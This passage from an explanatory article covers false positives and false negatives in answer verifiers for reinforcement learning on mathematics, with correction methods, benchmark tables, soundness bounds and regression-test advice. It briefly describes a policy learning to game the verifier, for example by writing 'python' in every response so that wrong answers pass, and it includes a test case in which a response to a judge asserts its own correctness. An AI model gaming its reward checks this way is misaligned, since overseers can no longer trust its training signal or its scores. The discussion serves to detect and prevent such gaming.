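GRPO cancels the backward correction, because normalising rewards within each group removes any constant added to all of them and any positive factor that multiplies them all. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and use the corrected values directly in the policy update.

The forward correction's two weights, n and n − 1, equal the received reward minus the constant 1 − n. Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the expected policy gradient, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1. So if errors are random, the expected gradient from uncorrected rewards is already in the right direction, but its size is scaled by 1 − p − n. Cai and colleagues describe the uncorrected gradient as biased, which is true of its size but not of its direction.

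The size does matter if training includes a KL penalty, and the backward correction restores the balance between reward and penalty. The choice of constant also affects how much the updates vary from one group to the next. But some of the improvement in the experiments could come from skipping GRPO's normalisation. When the verifier rejects all eight responses in a group, ordinary GRPO assigns each of them 0, whereas the forward correction with n = 20% assigns each −0.8. A run without normalisation or correction would show how much skipping normalisation contributes.

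#### Results with a real verifier

To estimate n during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the rejected responses to TinyV. In the first section's example, the rules accept 520 of 1,000 responses and reject 480. Suppose TinyV checks a random quarter of the rejections, 120 responses, and finds that 21 are correct. Multiplying by four gives an estimated 84 false negatives and a rate of 84/(84 + 520), or 13.9%, close to the true 14%. If TinyV also accepts three wrong responses in the sample, the estimate rises to 15.6%.

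The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rules | Rules and TinyV | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beats the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When Cai and colleagues deliberately supplied incorrect rates, the forward correction's results barely changed, while the backward correction's results got worse if the rates were too high.

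#### Errors that depend on the response

Both corrections assume that every wrong response has the same chance of passing and every correct one the same chance of failing. In practice, errors often share a cause. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight responses to the same problem. Independent errors would give a correlation of 0, although the problem's difficulty may explain part of the difference.

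Cai and colleagues found that the corrections can help even when the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. They set the false-negative rate to 5% for ordinary answer formats and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals or answers without a box, and kept the false-positive rate at 20%. Training on the uncorrected rewards lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and with the forward correction to 31.9%.

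This test doesn't include a phrase that makes every wrong answer pass, and neither correction could deal with one. Both use only the verdict, so they give correct and wrong responses the same value if the verifier accepts them. If the policy learns to write "python" in every response and the verifier accepts them all, no formula based only on the verdict can tell the correct responses from the wrong ones.

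### Narrowing the task

The designer can also avoid difficult comparisons by changing the question. A common method is to ask for a whole number instead of a fraction. The coin problem could end with "write the probability as a/b in lowest terms and give a + b", which makes the answer 3. An exact match is then enough, because the verifier no longer has to compare 1/2 with 0.5.

This rewording can introduce new false positives. If the correct fraction is 2/5, the requested sum is 7, but the wrong fractions 1/6 and 3/4 also give 7. Asking for 1,000a + b would avoid this as long as b is below 1,000. The rewording also adds a calculation, so a model that finds the correct probability can still give a wrong final answer.

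Stating the required format has a smaller drawback. An instruction such as "Give an exact fraction in lowest terms, in a single box" rules out 0.5 and 2/4 in advance. But a model that finds the right value and ignores the instruction now fails, so the score partly measures how well the model follows instructions. Reporting those cases separately would distinguish that ability from the ability to find the right value.

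The most drastic option is to remove problems that the verifier handles badly. Xu and colleagues say developers often exclude problems whose answers contain words or complicated LaTeX. To see what harm this might do, they trained models with the same rule-based verifier on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, which has mostly simple answers, and on 5,000 from Big-Math, which is more varied.

| Model | Training data | HardVerify-Math | MATH |
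|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepScaleR | 53.0% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 58.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepScaleR | 55.8% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Big-Math | 62.7% | 79.8% |

The models trained on simple answers scored 6 to 7 points lower on hard-to-verify problems and about the same on MATH. So training on the Big-Math problems was better than leaving such problems out, even with a verifier that rejected many correct answers to them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, and the Big-Math training problems were chosen to be difficult.

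A narrower benchmark also supports narrower claims. A model's score on whole-number answers doesn't show whether it can write a proof, describe a full set of solutions or construct an example.

### What perfect soundness can cost

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows how many correct responses a verifier that learns must reject to guarantee that it never accepts a wrong one. The verifier checks solutions one at a time, step by step, and gets feedback after each verdict on whether it was right. It starts with a finite set H of candidate rules for judging the steps, one of which is always correct.

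If the verifier may make both kinds of error, it can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, it eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, or 10 if the initial set H contains 1,024 candidates.

A verifier that must never accept a wrong step can accept a step only if all the remaining candidates in H accept it. Each false rejection may eliminate just one candidate, so in the worst case the verifier makes |H| − 1 mistakes, or 1,023 with 1,024 candidates. This can happen when exactly one of 1,024 possible steps is wrong and the verifier doesn't know which. It has to reject each new step until it has wrongly rejected 1,023 correct ones. If it may make one soundness mistake, it can accept every step until it accepts the wrong one. It then knows which step is wrong, so it makes one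 mistake in total.

Balcan and colleagues also bound the total number of mistakes when the verifier may make at most k soundness mistakes. The bound is the largest m for which

(m choose 0) + (m choose 1) + … + (m choose k + 1) ≤ |H|.

| Soundness mistakes allowed, k | Bound on all mistakes with 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |

Most of the extra mistakes therefore come from requiring that one kind of error never occur. For some sets of rules, this requirement adds no mistakes. For example, a verifier that learns which moves a puzzle permits can start by rejecting every unfamiliar move, then add each move it wrongly rejects to its list of legal moves. It never accepts an illegal move, and its total number of mistakes stays within the log₂|H| bound.

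The result applies to verifiers that learn from reliable feedback. A programmer can still fix false negatives in a parser like Math-Verify without making false positives more common. The result matters more for judges, which learn from examples and have to grade answers unlike any they have seen.

Balcan and colleagues argue that false rejections often do less harm than false acceptances, because a system can ask the model for another attempt. That's reasonable when the verifier filters responses for a user. But in GRPO, a false rejection can push the policy away from a correct answer.

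They also show that the source of a judge's training examples can matter. In their construction, when the judge wrongly rejects a correct step, the model proposes a bad step that it would otherwise almost never write. Examples collected with a perfect verifier don't contain this bad step, so a judge trained on them can't learn to reject it. This supports training a judge on responses that the model wrote while interacting with that judge.

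### A regression test for both errors

A regression test is a fixed set of cases that programmers rerun after every change to a program. For a verifier, each new rule needs a correct answer that should now pass and a similar wrong answer that should still fail. Without the wrong answers, a verifier that accepted everything would pass every test.

| Change | Should pass | Should still fail |
|---|---|---|
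| Ignore a full stop at the end | `12.` for 12 | `1.2` for 12 |
| Convert percentages | `50%` for 1/2 | `50` for 1/2 |
| Ignore the order of solutions | `3, -2` for −2 and 3 | `3, 2` for −2 and 3 |
| Allow text after the final box | `\boxed{4}`, then a check of the answer | `\boxed{4}`, then `\boxed{5}` as a correction |
| Consult a judge after a rejection | `odd` for "any odd number" | "My answer is certainly correct" |

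The pairs should come from equivalent variants and constructed wrong answers, as in the earlier sections, and from every error found in practice. The programmer then uses differential testing to compare the old and new versions of the verifier on a large set of real responses. Any newly accepted wrong answer is a reason to revise the change, even if the overall error rate has fallen, because a policy may learn to produce that answer more often.

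The real responses have to be recent. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. In the same study, it rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A single average from the start of training would not show either difference. Grading a fresh sample at each checkpoint, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, would reveal these changes.

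#### What a paper should report

Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error. A paper that proposes a new verifier should therefore report its effect on both, even if it aims to reduce only one. It should also state the answer contract, the verifier's version and settings, the judge's prompt, which model wrote the test responses, and what stage of training that model had reached. If the paper claims a benefit for training, it needs several training runs and a grader other than the verifier that supplied the rewards.

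Counts are more useful than percentages because readers can calculate whichever rate they need. For a hybrid, the counts should cover each stage separately. The first example in this section, scaled down to 1,000 responses, would look like this:

| Stage | Correct responses received | Correct, accepted | Wrong responses received | Wrong, accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 600 | 516 | 400 | 4 | 0 |
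| Judge | 84 | 42 | 396 | 12 | 0 |

In these two rows, the judge halves the false negatives, from 84 to 42, but quadruples the false positives, from 4 to 16.
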